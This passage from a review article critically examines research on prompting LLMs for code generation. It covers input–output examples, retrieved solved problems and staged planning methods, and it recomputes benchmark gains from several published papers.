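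The role was a developer who follows best practices, avoids code smells and writes simple, clean code, which makes it close to a one-sentence general guideline. It slightly improved quality and slightly lowered correctness, though the loss was not significant in the regression. Adding examples to the role and the step-by-step instruction increased code smells by more than a third.

### Why input–output examples help

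Examples might help because they teach the model something about programming, or because they state a requirement that the description left out. The types of error fit the second explanation better. Across all the prompts, 52.2% of GPT-4o's functions passed, 29.0% crashed, 18.4% ran but gave a wrong result, and 0.4% were not valid Python. The crashes came mostly from values of the wrong type, attributes that did not exist, and faulty imports. These mistakes don't necessarily show that the model is bad at programming, because 144 of the 221 functions use code from elsewhere in their class, file or project that the prompt doesn't include, and a skilled programmer with the same one-line description would also have to guess.

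Prompts with examples or a signature generally led to fewer of these crashes. The signature had the clearest effect of all five parts, although it only names the function and its inputs. Adding examples to it helped little. Examples provide much of the same information, since they show how many inputs the function takes and what kind of value it returns.

Khojah and colleagues also read 40 randomly chosen failures of functions that had passed under at least one other prompt. Some functions failed because the model didn't know that they belonged to a class, which the word `self` in the signature would have revealed. When examples corrected a wrong result, it was mainly because the original description had not specified edge cases or the format of inputs and outputs. This directly supports the specification explanation, but the sample favoured that explanation because it excluded functions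 that failed under every prompt. Some of those may have been too difficult for the models however clear the description was.

Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. It received the same incomplete descriptions, so the examples should have filled the same gaps, but they brought no significant gain and its errors followed no clear pattern. Perhaps a model has to be fairly capable to infer a rule from two cases. Mistral did benefit from a signature, which gives the number and names of the inputs directly.

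An accident during the experiment suggests that wrong information does harm, as one would expect if missing information is what matters. The prompt first told the models that a function "uses the following packages", but the list covered the whole file, including packages the function didn't need, and the models used the wrong ones. These errors became less of a problem after Khojah and colleagues reworded the prompt to say that the function had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them.

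### Which input–output examples help most

Khojah and colleagues always used two examples and did not vary them. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?*, compared many possible examples for the same function. Their "few-shot examples" are also input–output pairs, such as `incr_list([1,2,3]) == [2,3,4]`, not solved problems. They took these examples from the tests in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with far more tests, and scored the programs on different tests, so a model could not pass by repeating an answer from its prompt.

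A single program either passes or fails, which is too coarse to rank dozens of examples. Xu and colleagues therefore measured perplexity, which reflects how likely the model is to write the reference solution. If that solution y has n tokens and x is the prompt, then

perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token of the reference solution a probability of one half, on a geometric average. Lower is better. For the three larger models they tested, the effect of a single example was as follows:

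| Model | No example | Average example | Median example | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 4.73 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 2.31 |
| Llama (8B) | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.65 | 2.15 |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 3.21 | 3.35 | 3.15 | 1.76 |

For CodeLlama, an average example was no better than none, but the best example raised the typical probability per token from 0.31 to 0.57. Finding the best example requires trying every example against a known solution, so this method cannot pick it in advance. The best-example column is therefore an upper limit on what selection could achieve.

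Xu and colleagues then built two methods that choose examples in advance. One picks the examples that are least predictable to the model, on the theory that a predictable example adds no new information. The other trains a small neural network to predict which examples will help. They report average improvements in CodeLlama's pass@1 of 5.70% (± 2.17) and 5.05% (± 1.70). HumanEval+ has 164 problems and they set aside a fifth for testing, so if the scores come from that fifth, an improvement of five points amounts to fewer than two more problems solved.

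The link between perplexity and correct programs is also unclear. As evidence for it, Xu and colleagues report an average "perplexity" of 0.21 for failures and 0.64 for successes. By their own definition, perplexity can't be below 1 and should be lower for successes, so these figures must be in a different unit that the paper doesn't explain.

For a function that finds prime factors, the most helpful example was `factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5]` and the least helpful was `factorize(83) == [83]`. The answer for 83 would also fit a function that just puts its input into a list. The answer for 1000 shows that repeated factors appear separately and in ascending order. This fits well with the explanation that examples help by specifying the task. The second most helpful example, 2147483647, fits less well because it is also prime and so reveals no more about the output than 83 does. Maybe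 such a large number suggests that the function has to be fast, which would make an efficient reference solution more likely.

More examples helped up to about six, after which the improvement levelled off. CodeLlama ran about half as fast with ten examples as with none.

### Solved problems from the same olympiad

Contest statements usually include a sample input and output already, so a solved problem may add more than another such pair would. Shi and colleagues tested solved problems as examples on their 307 USACO problems, using a keyword search to choose the examples for each prompt. The model's first draft affected only the search, so the model was not revising an earlier answer. Both the baseline prompt and the prompt with examples asked the model to restate the problem, plan a solution and write pseudo-code before the program, so the model could reason before coding in both conditions.

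GPT-4's solve rate rose from 8.7% to 14.3% when the prompt included two retrieved problems, or about 17 more problems solved. GPT-3.5's rose from 0.6% to 5.5% with one retrieved problem, or about 15 more solved. GPT-4's rate rose from 19.1% to 26.2% on Bronze problems, from 3.1% to 9.5% on Silver and from 0.2% to 3.6% on Gold, but it solved no Platinum problems with or without retrieved problems. Retrieved textbook chapters helped GPT-4 less, raising its overall rate to 10.3%.

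The highest score, 20.2%, came from combining retrieved problems with up to three rounds of reflection. Reflection alone gave 12.4%. Reflection includes execution feedback, so the 20.2% does not measure the effect of examples alone. Reflection alone barely helped GPT-3.5 (1.0%), so the weaker model could use retrieved solutions but not its own test results.

In one case, GPT-4 failed Milk Routing, a Silver problem, because it put a standard shortest-path algorithm into a single function and made several small mistakes. The search then found Milk Pumping, a Gold problem that needs the same algorithm, and GPT-4 copied much of the structure of that problem's solution. GPT-4 had already chosen the algorithm, so the example helped by giving it a reliable implementation.

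Shi and colleagues tested whether a retrieved problem helps only by reminding the model of a published solution it saw in training. They removed the solutions from the retrieved text, leaving only the problem descriptions, and report that 3.18% of the "maximum performance" remained. This figure probably refers to the gain from retrieval, since otherwise it would mean a solve rate below 0.5%, far worse than with no retrieval. On that reading, a related problem adds almost nothing without its solution. The solution code itself could still trigger a memory, but Shi and colleagues also compared the model's programs with the official solutions and found no significant overlap.

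Retrieval may also leak solutions because USACO sometimes reuses a setting, for example by giving a Gold and a Platinum problem the same story. For 33% of the newly solved problems, Shi and colleagues found a problem with the same setting among those retrieved. They argue that such problems need very different algorithms, so the solution to one doesn't reveal the solution to the other. Excluding all of these cases still leaves two thirds of the newly solved problems.

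Later models score far higher with this kind of help, but we can't tell from their scores how much the help contributed. The *USACO* page of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, at 38.1% and DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, at 39.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.7% with its high reasoning setting and 29.3% without it. The page has no bare-prompt results for comparison, and each score comes from a single run.

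Outside programming contests, a solved example may convey local conventions more than an algorithm. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) compared fixed examples with retrieved ones for specialised code. Fixed examples made the output slightly more similar to the target code, and retrieved examples made it substantially more so. Whether retrieved examples also improved accuracy depended on their quality.

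### Similar problems against arbitrary ones

Shi and colleagues compared similar problems with none, but not with arbitrary ones. The model may have benefited from a related algorithm, or just from seeing any well-made solution in the right format. An experiment with all three conditions can split the total effect in two:

similar − none = (arbitrary − none) + (similar − arbitrary)

The difference in results between prompts with an arbitrary example and prompts with no example is the effect of including any solved problem, including the format it demonstrates and the distraction it causes. Replacing the arbitrary example with one similar to the target problem isolates the effect of relevance, since both prompts have the same form and roughly the same length.

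Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ran this comparison on 342 contest problems from the xCodeEval benchmark. They point out that similar wording is a poor guide to relevance. Choosing the most expensive gift within a budget and choosing the best set of gifts within a budget sound alike, but binary search solves only the first. Picking the strongest safe crystal for a spaceship sounds different from both, yet it has the same solution as the single-gift problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a search tool, SolveRank, to match problems by their solutions. They had DeepSeek-R1 retell each training problem with a new story, then trained the tool to match the two versions.

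They report percentages by difficulty rating. For GPT-4o, those percentages imply the following numbers of solved problems:

| Difficulty rating | Problems | No example | Random | Keyword search | SolveRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1400 | 222 | 178 | 161 | 166 | 171 |
| 1401 to 2000 | 84 | 31 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Above 2000 | 36 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 342 | 214 | 201 | 208 | 214 |

GPT-4o solved the same number of problems overall with SolveRank's examples as with none. It solved seven fewer easy problems and seven more of the 120 harder ones. With random examples, it solved 17 fewer easy problems and four more harder ones than with no examples. It therefore solved 10 more easy problems and three more harder ones with relevant examples than with random ones, but more than half of the gain on harder problems came from having any example at all.

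Zhang and colleagues emphasise the harder problems, where the solve rate rose from 30.0% to 35.8%. On the hardest ones, three of the five methods lowered GPT-4o's score compared with using no examples, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the retrieval methods improved performance on medium and hard problems. GPT-3.5 solved fewer problems overall with every kind of example, falling from about 121 to 96 with random examples and 105 with SolveRank.

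Better retrieval helped surprisingly little. In a test on the retold problems, SolveRank ranked a correct match first 68% of the time, compared with 13% for the keyword search. But on the 120 harder problems, SolveRank led to 43 solutions and the keyword search to 42. A possible reason is that real collections seldom contain a problem with exactly the same solution, so even a very good search tool often has no match to find.

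Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, made the same comparison with six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They searched the CodeContests training problems for up to three with similar descriptions, and found at least one for 81 of the 165 test problems. They tested only those 81, so their results apply where a match exists. The Codeforces website, which hosts the original contests, judged the programs. Converted from percentages to solved problems, the results are:

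| Model | No example | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All, out of 486 | 87 | 84 | 99 |

Similar examples gained 12 solutions in total and random ones lost three, so relevance accounts for a difference of 15, and the mere presence of an example did not help here. However, each example came with its similarity score and topic tags. The scores indicated which examples matched poorly, and a tag such as "binary search" could suggest the algorithm even without the code.

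Any one model provides very little evidence. DeepSeek-R1's three scores differ by only two problems at each step. Baggio and colleagues also report that its rating on number theory rose from 1604 to 2191 with similar examples, but its net gain was only two problems overall, so a jump that large must depend on very few problems. All six models did improve with similar examples. If the models were independent, the probability of six changes in the same direction by chance would be about 0.03, but they all worked on the same 81 problems with the same examples, so a few lucky matches could have helped several of them at once.

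The overall gain is 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of that size in one model would require about 1,256 problems if an example changes the outcome on 10% of them (by the formula for paired tests, 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.025² ≈ 1,256). That is about 15 times as many problems as Baggio and colleagues had.

An arbitrary example may harm reasoning models by shortening their reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b reasoned much more briefly on LiveCodeBench problems when the prompt contained irrelevant or additional material. In a conversation with several turns, Qwen's reasoning was nearly 3.6 times shorter than with the problem alone. The experiment didn't include solved problems as examples, but an unrelated solved problem is also additional material. DeepSeek-R1's small loss with random examples would fit this pattern, although a loss of two problems could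 just as well be chance.

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of one example with none, having varied the number of retrieved problems. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of the USACO problems with none, 13.0% with one, 14.3% with two, 13.1% with three and 12.4% with four. The first example accounted for about three quarters of the largest gain, and adding a third or fourth made the result slightly worse. They chose the best number on the same problems they used for the final score, so the advantage of two over one, about four problems, may be luck. The gain from the first example is about 13 problems. That example was always the closest match the search could find, so the gain combines the effects of having an example and of its relevance.

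## Staged methods tested by their inventors

Several teams have designed staged methods and reported large gains over a bare prompt. Each team also chose the prompts it compared its method with. The earliest experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. But newer papers re-run the same methods as baselines, which gives some idea of how much of the original gains remains.

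### Outlines made of sequences, branches and loops

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did little for programs in 2023. On HumanEval, it raised ChatGPT's score by less than a point over a prompt with solved problems alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, blamed the form of the reasoning. If a model writes a flat list of steps, the list doesn't show which steps belong inside which loop. They therefore asked the model for an outline that uses three structures, which together suffice for any program: a sequence of steps, a branch that depends on a condition, and a loop. The outline starts with the program's input and output. For a function that finds the first repeated character in a text, it looks roughly like this:

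```text
Input: text, a string
Output: the repeated character
1: for every character in text:             (loop)
2:     if text contains it more than once:  (branch)
3:         return this character
4: return None
```

The method uses two requests. The first shows the model three solved problems with outlines and asks for an outline of the new problem. The second shows the same three problems and outlines, now with code, warns that the new outline may contain errors, and asks the model to check it and write the program. The warning is apt, because the outline above doesn't quite match its code in the prompt. For the text "abba", the outline returns "a", the first character that has a duplicate, but the code returns "b", the first character to appear a second time.

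The models were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and Codex (code-davinci-002), both from OpenAI. Besides HumanEval, the tests used MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three tests each, and MBCPP, its C++ counterpart, with 500 and 435 test problems respectively. The few-shot and step-by-step prompts contained the same three solved problems as the new method. The pass@1 scores, in per cent, were:

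| Prompt | ChatGPT, HumanEval | ChatGPT, MBPP | ChatGPT, MBCPP | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | Codex, MBCPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 49.7 | 37.1 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 40.3 |
| Few-shot | 52.5 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
| Step-by-step | 53.3 | 41.8 | 53.5 | 43.8 | 35.7 | 45.8 |
| Structured outline | 60.6 | 47.0 | 57.1 | 49.8 | 38.3 | 48.3 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 13.79% is relative. On HumanEval, ChatGPT scored 60.64% with the paper's method and 53.29% with the step-by-step prompt, a difference of 7.35 percentage points. In the other five comparisons, the paper's method led by between 2.6 and 6 points.

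The equal number of examples makes this comparison fairer than most, but the new method still had an advantage in its settings. With the three older prompts, the model wrote code at a temperature of 0.8, so chance could put a wrong token into an otherwise sound program. With the structured outline, the model wrote the outline at 0.8 but the code at 0, always taking the likeliest token. That would raise pass@1 whatever the outline contained. It would matter less when the model has several tries, and the structured outline's lead with ChatGPT on HumanEval does shrink to 1.8 points with five tries instead of one.

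Li, Li and colleagues put a limit on the size of this effect with an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure again. They kept the two requests but let the model write plain steps instead of loops and branches, and ChatGPT then scored 55.7% on HumanEval. About five of the 7.35 points therefore seem to come from the structure, and the rest from some mixture of the temperature, the separate requests, the request to check the outline, and the input and output lines.

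They also tried pseudo-code in place of the outline, which is closer to the chain in Wang and colleagues' trial, and got only 55.2%. The difference is subtle. An outline may contain "calculate the sum of the list" where pseudo-code spells out the loop that adds the numbers, and a quarter of the outlines they inspected were nearly pseudo-code. They think the more abstract outline lets the model choose an approach first and work out the details later. Ten developers who rated 200 programs per prompt also found the code from structured outlines the easiest to maintain, at 1.87 out of 2, compared with 1.62 for step-by-step prompts and 1.37 for bare ones.

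### Self-planning

Another group at Peking University preferred plain numbered steps. In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) first show the model eight problems with human-written plans and ask it to plan the new problem in the same way. The model then writes the program from the problem and its own plan. Each step in the plan is a short, high-level command, such as "Check if a number is prime", that leaves the method of checking to the code.

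The main experiments used the same Codex model at a temperature of 0. The eight example problems came from HumanEval itself, which left 156 for testing. The following table gives the number of problems solved, converted from percentages. The last column is for HumanEval-ET, a version of HumanEval with more than 100 extra tests per problem.

| Prompt | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 75 | 58 |
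| Eight solved problems | 82 | 69 |
| Eight problems with step-by-step reasoning | 84 | 71 |
| Self-planning | 94 | 72 |

The 25.4% gain in the abstract is also relative. Self-planning raises the HumanEval score from 48.1% to 60.3%, or 12.2 points, but this compares a prompt with eight examples to a prompt with none. Compared with a prompt containing eight solved problems, the gain is 7.7 points. It nearly disappears under the stricter tests, where self-planning solves three more problems than the prompt with solved problems and one more than step-by-step reasoning. Of the 94 self-planning programs that passed the original tests, 22 failed the additional ones, compared with 13 of the 84 from step-by-step prompts. Perhaps such high-level plans lead the model to the right method but leave out unusual cases.

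Chance could also account for part of the lead. Self-planning beat step-by-step reasoning by 6.4 points on 156 HumanEval problems and by 1.2 points on the 427 problems of a cleaned-up version of MBPP. If two methods get different results on a fifth of the problems, a paired test on 156 problems can reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more.

Jiang and colleagues also tested many variants of their method. With one example plan instead of eight, the score fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, so more than half of the gain over the bare prompt depended on the extra examples. The model scored higher, at 62.8%, when it wrote its plan and program in one response instead of in separate requests, although the examples then included code as well as plans. When it wrote a separate piece of code for each step of the plan, the score fell to 28.2%, because the model often didn't stop in the right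 place.

Self-planning helped more on harder problems, raising the score by 6 points on those GPT-4 had rated easy and by 19 on the middle and hardest groups. The benefit also depended on the model. The score of a smaller model, code-cushman-001, fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it wrote its own plans, but rose when it was given the larger model's plans.

### Running the program between stages

*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* describes a much longer procedure, built for the contest problems in CodeContests. The model

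1. restates the problem in bullet points;
2. explains why each sample input leads to its output;
3. describes two or three possible solutions in words and ranks them;
4. writes six to eight additional tests;
5. writes a first program, which software runs on some of the tests, and tries again until one passes or the attempts run out;
6. repairs the program against the sample tests, with the error messages in view;
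7. repairs it against the tests it wrote itself.

Some of the tests the model writes will be wrong, so a correct program could fail them. To guard against this, a repaired program must still pass every test that an earlier version passed. The developers at CodiumAI call these tests anchors. A repair made to satisfy a wrong test will often fail an anchor, and the software can then reject the repair.

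With the staged method instead of a direct prompt, GPT-4's pass@5 score rose from 19% to 44% on the 107 validation problems and from 12% to 29% on the 165 final-test problems. The pass@5 scores of GPT-3.5 and the open model DeepSeek-33B rose by 9 to 13 points. Each submission takes 15 to 20 calls to the model with the staged method, so five submissions take about 100 calls, compared with five for the direct prompt.

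The paper has no ablation, so it is unclear which of the seven stages help enough to justify including them. Its appendix reports, without figures, that neither elaborate single prompts nor chains without repeated runs brought any significant improvement, because the model kept ignoring details of the long problem descriptions. If that is right, the gain comes from execution feedback. Wang and colleagues tested a six-step chain of the kind that didn't work here, though with a newer model and different problems.

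More recent methods of this type try to use fewer model calls. Doan, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *CollabCoder*, point out that earlier systems usually keep the first plan and repair only the code, which can't work if the plan is wrong. When a program fails its tests, their system has the model analyse the plan, the code, and how well the two match. A weighted vote over the three analyses decides whether to revise the plan or the code. The system also records earlier repairs to avoid repeating them, and it stops after at most five rounds.

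With the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CollabCoder solved 95.7% of HumanEval, compared with 85.4% for a bare prompt and 90.2% for MapCoder, an older system that writes and tries several plans. CollabCoder used 4.1 calls and about 4,100 tokens per problem, while MapCoder used 9.1 calls and about 9,200 tokens, and the bare prompt used fewer than 500 tokens. On the harder LiveCodeBench and xCodeEval problems, Doan and colleagues report that CollabCoder improved on strong baselines by 11% to 20%.

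### Objectives instead of steps

In *Chain of Grounded Objectives*, Yeo, Hwang and Ma (2025) suggest that the model should first write only what the program must achieve, rather than a plan for how to solve the problem. The first request is little more than "Write objectives for the problem." The second gives the model the problem and the resulting list, and asks for code. For the Lost Cow, an objective might be "return the total distance walked until the farmer meets the cow", with no mention of loops or turning points.

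They compared this with several older methods, including self-planning and a three-stage chain in which the model writes requirements, then pseudo-code, then the program. Nobody runs the code in any of them. These are some of the pass@1 scores, in per cent:

| Prompt | Llama3-8B, HumanEval | Llama3-70B, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | Llama3.1-8B, LiveCodeBench | Llama3.1-70B, LiveCodeBench | GPT-3.5, LiveCodeBench |
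|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 54.4 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 | 35.5 |
| Self-planning | 60.1 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 30.0 | 48.3 | 38.3 |
| Pseudo-code chain | 52.4 | 79.9 | 75.4 | 25.5 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Objectives | 62.4 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 40.8 |

The objectives beat the bare prompt in every column, but they don't always beat the best rival, and where they do, the lead is small. The published percentages imply 400 LiveCodeBench problems, so 49.0% and 48.3% differ by about three problems. Yeo and colleagues stress the hard problems, where GPT-3.5 rose from 20.0% to 24.4% while the other staged methods fell below the bare prompt. There were only 90 hard problems, so GPT-3.5 solved four more than with the bare prompt, and Llama3.1-70B solved one more.

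The difference in length is clearer. On LiveCodeBench, Llama3.1-70B wrote an average of 187 tokens before the program when it wrote objectives, and 855 when it wrote requirements and pseudo-code. If accuracy is about equal, the shorter text is the better choice.

The pseudo-code chain is the method most similar to the chain that Wang and colleagues tested, and its effect also depends on the model. It helped the 70-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5, but the 8-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with it than with the problem alone. In Wang and colleagues' trial, Llama3-8b scored 20 points lower on LeetCode with the chain. The loss here is only two points on HumanEval and five on MBPP, so something else must have contributed to the larger drop, such as the memorised solutions or the extra rounds of checking.

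### When to skip the plan

If planning helps on hard problems and sometimes hurts on easy ones, a system could plan only when necessary. *AdaCoder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first has the model write a program without a plan, then runs it on the sample tests in the problem statement. If the program passes, the process ends. If it fails, a script repairs simple faults such as wrong indentation, unfinished functions and missing imports. If the repaired program still fails, the model writes a plan based on the error and starts again, up to five times.

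Zhu and colleagues arrived at this design after running four existing systems on HumanEval with six open models. MapCoder, which always plans, raised the scores the most but used about 24 times as many tokens as a bare prompt. Two of the others, AgentCoder and self-collaboration, lowered the average score. MapCoder solved 97 problems on average and the other three systems 77, but MapCoder missed 21 of those 77. They conclude that planned and unplanned attempts complement each other. That is plausible, but two runs of the same system would also solve somewhat different problems, and self-collaboration, which they count as unplanned, has its own planning stage.

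AdaCoder improved the results of all ten models tested. On HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B rose from 32.7% to 63.4% and GPT-4o from 90.2% to 98.2%. AdaCoder used on average three times as many tokens as a bare prompt, but far fewer than MapCoder.

The planning deserves only part of the credit. The paper's ablation gives relative losses, from which the scores for CodeLlama-7B follow:

| Version | HumanEval score |
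|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 32.7% |
| AdaCoder without plans or scripted repairs | about 41.5% |
| AdaCoder with repairs but no plans | about 48.8% |
| Complete AdaCoder | 63.4% |

About half of the improvement came without any plan. A user could presumably have gotten some of that half with a bare prompt, by running the sample tests and adding missing imports afterward.

AdaCoder needs sample tests to decide when to plan. In *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use a small model, Qwen3-8B, to label each problem as simple or complex in advance. For simple problems, the main model receives three solved examples and writes the code directly. For complex ones, it first states the inputs, the required output, and the algorithm's central idea and running time.

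Their results with the large open model DeepSeek-V3 illustrate why this might be worthwhile. On HumanEval, their own two-step method scored 92.1%, compared with 85.6% for the bare prompt. On the easier MBPP problems, it scored 80.7%, compared with 89.0% for the bare prompt. When the labels decided which method to use for each problem, the scores were 91.8% on HumanEval and 90.2% on MBPP. The system also used 46% fewer tokens on average than methods that always reason in two stages. The labels seem to be rough guesses, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B disagreed on more than a fifth of the problems in both sets. Yet replacing one labeller with the other changed the final score by only about half a point.

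A plan can make the code worse even when a capable model writes it. In a test reported in *Review Beats Planning* (2026), a reasoning model wrote the plans and a specialised coding model wrote the programs. The pair did worse on HumanEval+ than the coding model alone, and the plans introduced errors in 15 of 164 problems. This paper too argues for its own method, which is to have the reasoning model review the finished code instead.

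### Self-planning in other inventors' hands

Since three of these newer papers use self-planning as a baseline, we can compare its original result with those of people who had no stake in its success. The HumanEval scores, in per cent, are:

| Tested by | Model | Bare | Self-planning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | 48.1 | 60.3 | +12.2 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 54.4 | 60.1 | +5.7 |
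| Yeo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 | +1.1 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Llama3-70B | 76.9 | 79.5 | +2.6 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 46.0 | 58.9 | +12.9 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 75.5 | 72.8 | −2.7 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.6 | 80.4 | −5.2 |
| Doan and colleagues | Seed-Coder-8B | 18.9 | 82.3 | +63.4 |
| Doan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 | 87.8 | +2.4 |
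| Doan and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |

When the bare prompt already solved more than 70% of the problems, self-planning changed the score by between −5.2 and +2.6 points. All larger gains occurred where the bare prompt scored low. High starting scores leave less room for improvement, which may explain the small gains but can't explain the losses.

Structured outlines had similarly mixed results in Li, Huang and colleagues' tests. On HumanEval, the outlines raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 85.6% to 91.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's from 75.5% to 65.3%. On MBPP, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 89.0% to 79.3%, equivalent to about 41 of 427 problems.

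These re-runs aren't neutral either, because each comes from a team promoting a rival method, which has more reason to tune its own prompts than somebody else's. A poor score for self-planning may just reflect a careless implementation. The true benefit could lie between the inventors' figures and their rivals'.

### What the inventors could and couldn't control

A method's measured gain depends as much on the bare prompt's score as on its own, and bare scores vary widely between papers. With a bare prompt, GPT-3.5 solves 49.7% of HumanEval in the structured-outline paper, 60.3% in the AdaCoder paper and 71.6% in Yeo and colleagues' tests. Model versions and temperatures differ, but the 22-point spread is twice the gain from structured outlines over the bare prompt. Zhu and colleagues apparently took their bare scores for OpenAI's models from published figures, so AdaCoder's improvement on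 those models may partly reflect differences in version and settings.

Some scores from bare prompts are so low that they probably reflect formatting problems. Seed-Coder-8B scores 18.9% on HumanEval with a bare prompt but 82.3% when simply asked to reason in steps. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B is another likely case. Li, Huang and colleagues got 46.0% from it with a bare prompt and a limit of 300 tokens, while Zhu and colleagues got 58.5%. Adding three solved examples raised the 46.0% to 72.7%, a larger gain than either self-planning or structured outlines produced. Perhaps the model had been spending its 300 tokens on explanations, and the examples taught it to write only code. Any scaffold that fixes such a problem will raise the score substantially, whether or not it improves the model's reasoning.

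Staged methods also have the advantage of extra computation, which most headline comparisons don't control for. Self-planning used nearly 12 times as many tokens as the bare prompt, mainly to read the eight examples, and AlphaCodium made about 20 times as many calls. With the same amount of computation, one could run the bare prompt several times and keep a program that passes the sample tests.

A team whose new chain does no better than the problem statement alone has little to write about, so readers mostly see the chains that did better. No single paper can remove this publication bias, but *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* includes a welcome appendix on failed ideas.

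The inventors can answer some of these objections. Li, Li and colleagues changed the example problems and had three different people write the outlines, and ChatGPT's HumanEval score stayed between 59.4% and 60.6%, always well above its score with step-by-step prompts. Their method also scored highest with both models on all three problem sets, which luck would rarely produce. Jiang and colleagues found gains in Java, JavaScript and Go as well as Python. They also kept their original two-phase design as the main method although another variant scored higher, so they didn't simply choose the luckiest result.

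Such checks make it unlikely that the gains on those older models were pure chance, but they help less in finding the cause. An ablation compares a method with a reduced version of itself, so it can identify a useful part but can't correct for a weak bare prompt. It also doesn't show whether the model uses what the plan says or merely benefits from writing something first. *Self-planning* changed several things at once, and *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) separates two of them by asking for the plan either as comments above the code in a single response or in a separate call.

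## Removing stages: self-checks, real test results and equal budgets

A staged chain combines a plan, checks and often more than one attempt at the program, and any of these could be what helps. Researchers can narrow down the cause by removing a stage and measuring again, or by giving the bare prompt as many attempts as the chain gets.

### Three systems with and without test results

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, re-ran methods that other teams had built for older models. They used GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On HumanEval, they compared a bare prompt and a step-by-step prompt with three multi-stage systems:

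- In AgentCoder, one copy of the model writes tests and another writes the program. Software runs the program on those tests and returns the results, which the second copy uses to revise its code over several rounds.
- Self-collaboration gives three copies of the model the roles of analyst, coder and tester. They pass the work to each other as a small software team would.
- LDB starts from a finished program and divides it into small blocks. It runs the program, records the values of the variables after each block, and has the model check the blocks one by one against the task.

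They then removed the test results and the repair rounds from each system and kept the rest. The pass@1 scores, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| Step-by-step | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| AgentCoder without feedback | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| Self-collaboration without feedback | 90.2 | 94.1 |
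| LDB without feedback | 91.5 | 94.4 |

With GPT-4o, AgentCoder solved about ten more of the 164 problems than the bare prompt when it received feedback, and about four fewer than the bare prompt when it didn't. The division into roles therefore slightly hurt performance, but the test results and repair rounds more than offset this. With o1-mini, AgentCoder solved two more problems than the bare prompt when it received feedback and seven fewer when it didn't.

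The smaller differences probably mean nothing. LDB works by tracking a program as it runs, so removing execution should leave little of it, yet the version without execution still scored 1.1 points above the bare prompt with GPT-4o. The step-by-step prompt had the same lead. For o1-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI doesn't reveal, the step-by-step prompt contained reasoning written by GPT-4o, and its score did not differ significantly from the bare prompt's.

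HumanEval also leaves little room for improvement, since o1-mini failed only about ten problems with the bare prompt. About four of those failures (nearly 40%) occurred because the standard grading tools could not process the answer's format. If those programs were otherwise correct, fixing the format would have raised the bare prompt's score to about 96.3%, the same as LDB's.

The systems cost considerably more. These are the averages per problem:

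| Method | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: seconds | o1-mini: answer tokens | o1-mini: reasoning tokens | o1-mini: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 369 | 6.6 | 920 | 636 | 9.6 |
| Step-by-step | 401 | 15.8 | 1,269 | 540 | 13.2 |
| AgentCoder | 615 | 10.0 | 1,748 | 1,162 | 25.4 |
| Self-collaboration | 733 | 13.9 | 1,859 | 891 | 17.6 |
| LDB | 703 | 19.4 | 2,626 | 1,824 | 39.1 |

AgentCoder looks worthwhile with GPT-4o, where it solved ten more problems than the bare prompt using less than twice the tokens. With o1-mini, LDB solved about four more problems than the bare prompt but took four times as long.

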